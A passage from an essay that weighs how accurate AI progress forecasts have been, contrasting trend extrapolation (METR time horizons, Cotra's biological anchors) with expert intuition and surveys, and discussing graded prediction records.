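People also remember the forecasts that worked. Kokotajlo became well known partly because of "What 2026 Looks Like", an essay he wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Nobody has counted the forgotten essays from that year that were wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises the accuracy of Kokotajlo's essay, but notes that he predicted a wave of AI propaganda that never came and expected AI to beat people at the game Diplomacy about three years later than it did. Scott Alexander, who wrote that praise,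 had helped write *AI 2027*.

A forecaster can avoid this by grading every prediction. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has scored all 69 of its predictions from 2018 to 2025, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is more honest than a list of successes, but a 48% hit rate means little unless we know how hard the predictions were. Predictions still awaiting a verdict also make a score harder to interpret. In April 2026, the Hamburg tracker listed 27 of its 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, which is 51% of the total but 87% of the 31 that had received a verdict.

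A forecast can also predict a milestone correctly but misjudge what it would mean. In 2023 Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether an AI that won Olympiad gold would be AGI. Sanderson thought it would be one more benchmark. In *Grant Sanderson*, their 2026 conversation, Patel concedes that Sanderson was right. Chess followed the same pattern in 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov but was not a general intelligence. Anyone who plans to be convinced by a future test result should decide beforehand what else they expect to change when it arrives.

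### Trends against expert intuition

The best-known study of AI predictions is Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing to* (2012). It drew on 257 predictions going back to 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those 95 put it 15 to 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were made. Simon's forecast of twenty years falls in that range. Because the predicted wait stayed about the same as the decades passed, it probably reflects what felt reasonable to forecasters more than any evidence.

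Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked like those of non-experts. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and they agreed. The study is still good evidence that people favour a certain span of years in their predictions, but it is no evidence that expertise is useless.

Other evidence does suggest that experts lack a settled view. Respondents to the 2023 survey predicted that machines could do every task by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. Occupations are made of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Because rewording the question moved the forecast by 69 years, we can't use this method to determine whether independent AI is five or fifty years away.

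Trends have done better on regularly measured quantities. In April 2025 OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 110 minutes. Over the 19 months to November 2026, METR's seven-month doubling time would have raised that to 12 hours, and a four-month doubling time to 49 hours. The actual figure was about 40 hours. METR's stated range of 3 to 12 months per doubling allowed anything from 5 to about 150 hours. Extending the trend gave the right direction and rough size, but a forecaster still had to judge which period's growth rate to use.

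Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors shows how one weak input can spoil a trend-based forecast. In a passage quoted in a LessWrong comment on the grading of *AI 2027*, Alexander finds that Cotra came close on how much developers would spend and how cheap chips would become. But Cotra assumed that training methods would become about 30% more efficient each year, and they improved by about 200% a year. Over five years, the first rate gives a 4-fold gain and the second a 240-fold gain. The 30% estimate rested mainly on one study of an old image-recognition program, for which researchers had already found the easy improvements.

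Short-range forecasts by informed people have been both too high and too low. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines an AI Digest survey whose participants expected the best model to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by December 2025. It scored 81%. Participants also underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half, according to AI Futures Project. These errors are much smaller than Simon's or Hinton's, probably because the questions were precise and the deadline was a year away.

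Trends therefore deserve more trust than intuition on questions such as how long a task agents will be able to finish in METR's tests a year from now, though the forecast could be off by perhaps a factor of three in either direction. Neither method has reliably predicted when a machine will take over a whole job. Extrapolating from the falling error rates of self-driving cars would not have accounted for the construction closures and traffic light outages that still stop them, and extrapolating from time horizons leaves out the equivalent problems in an office. The closest precedent for those problems is Waymo, which took five years to get from one ride without a driver to a service open to the public in one city's suburbs.
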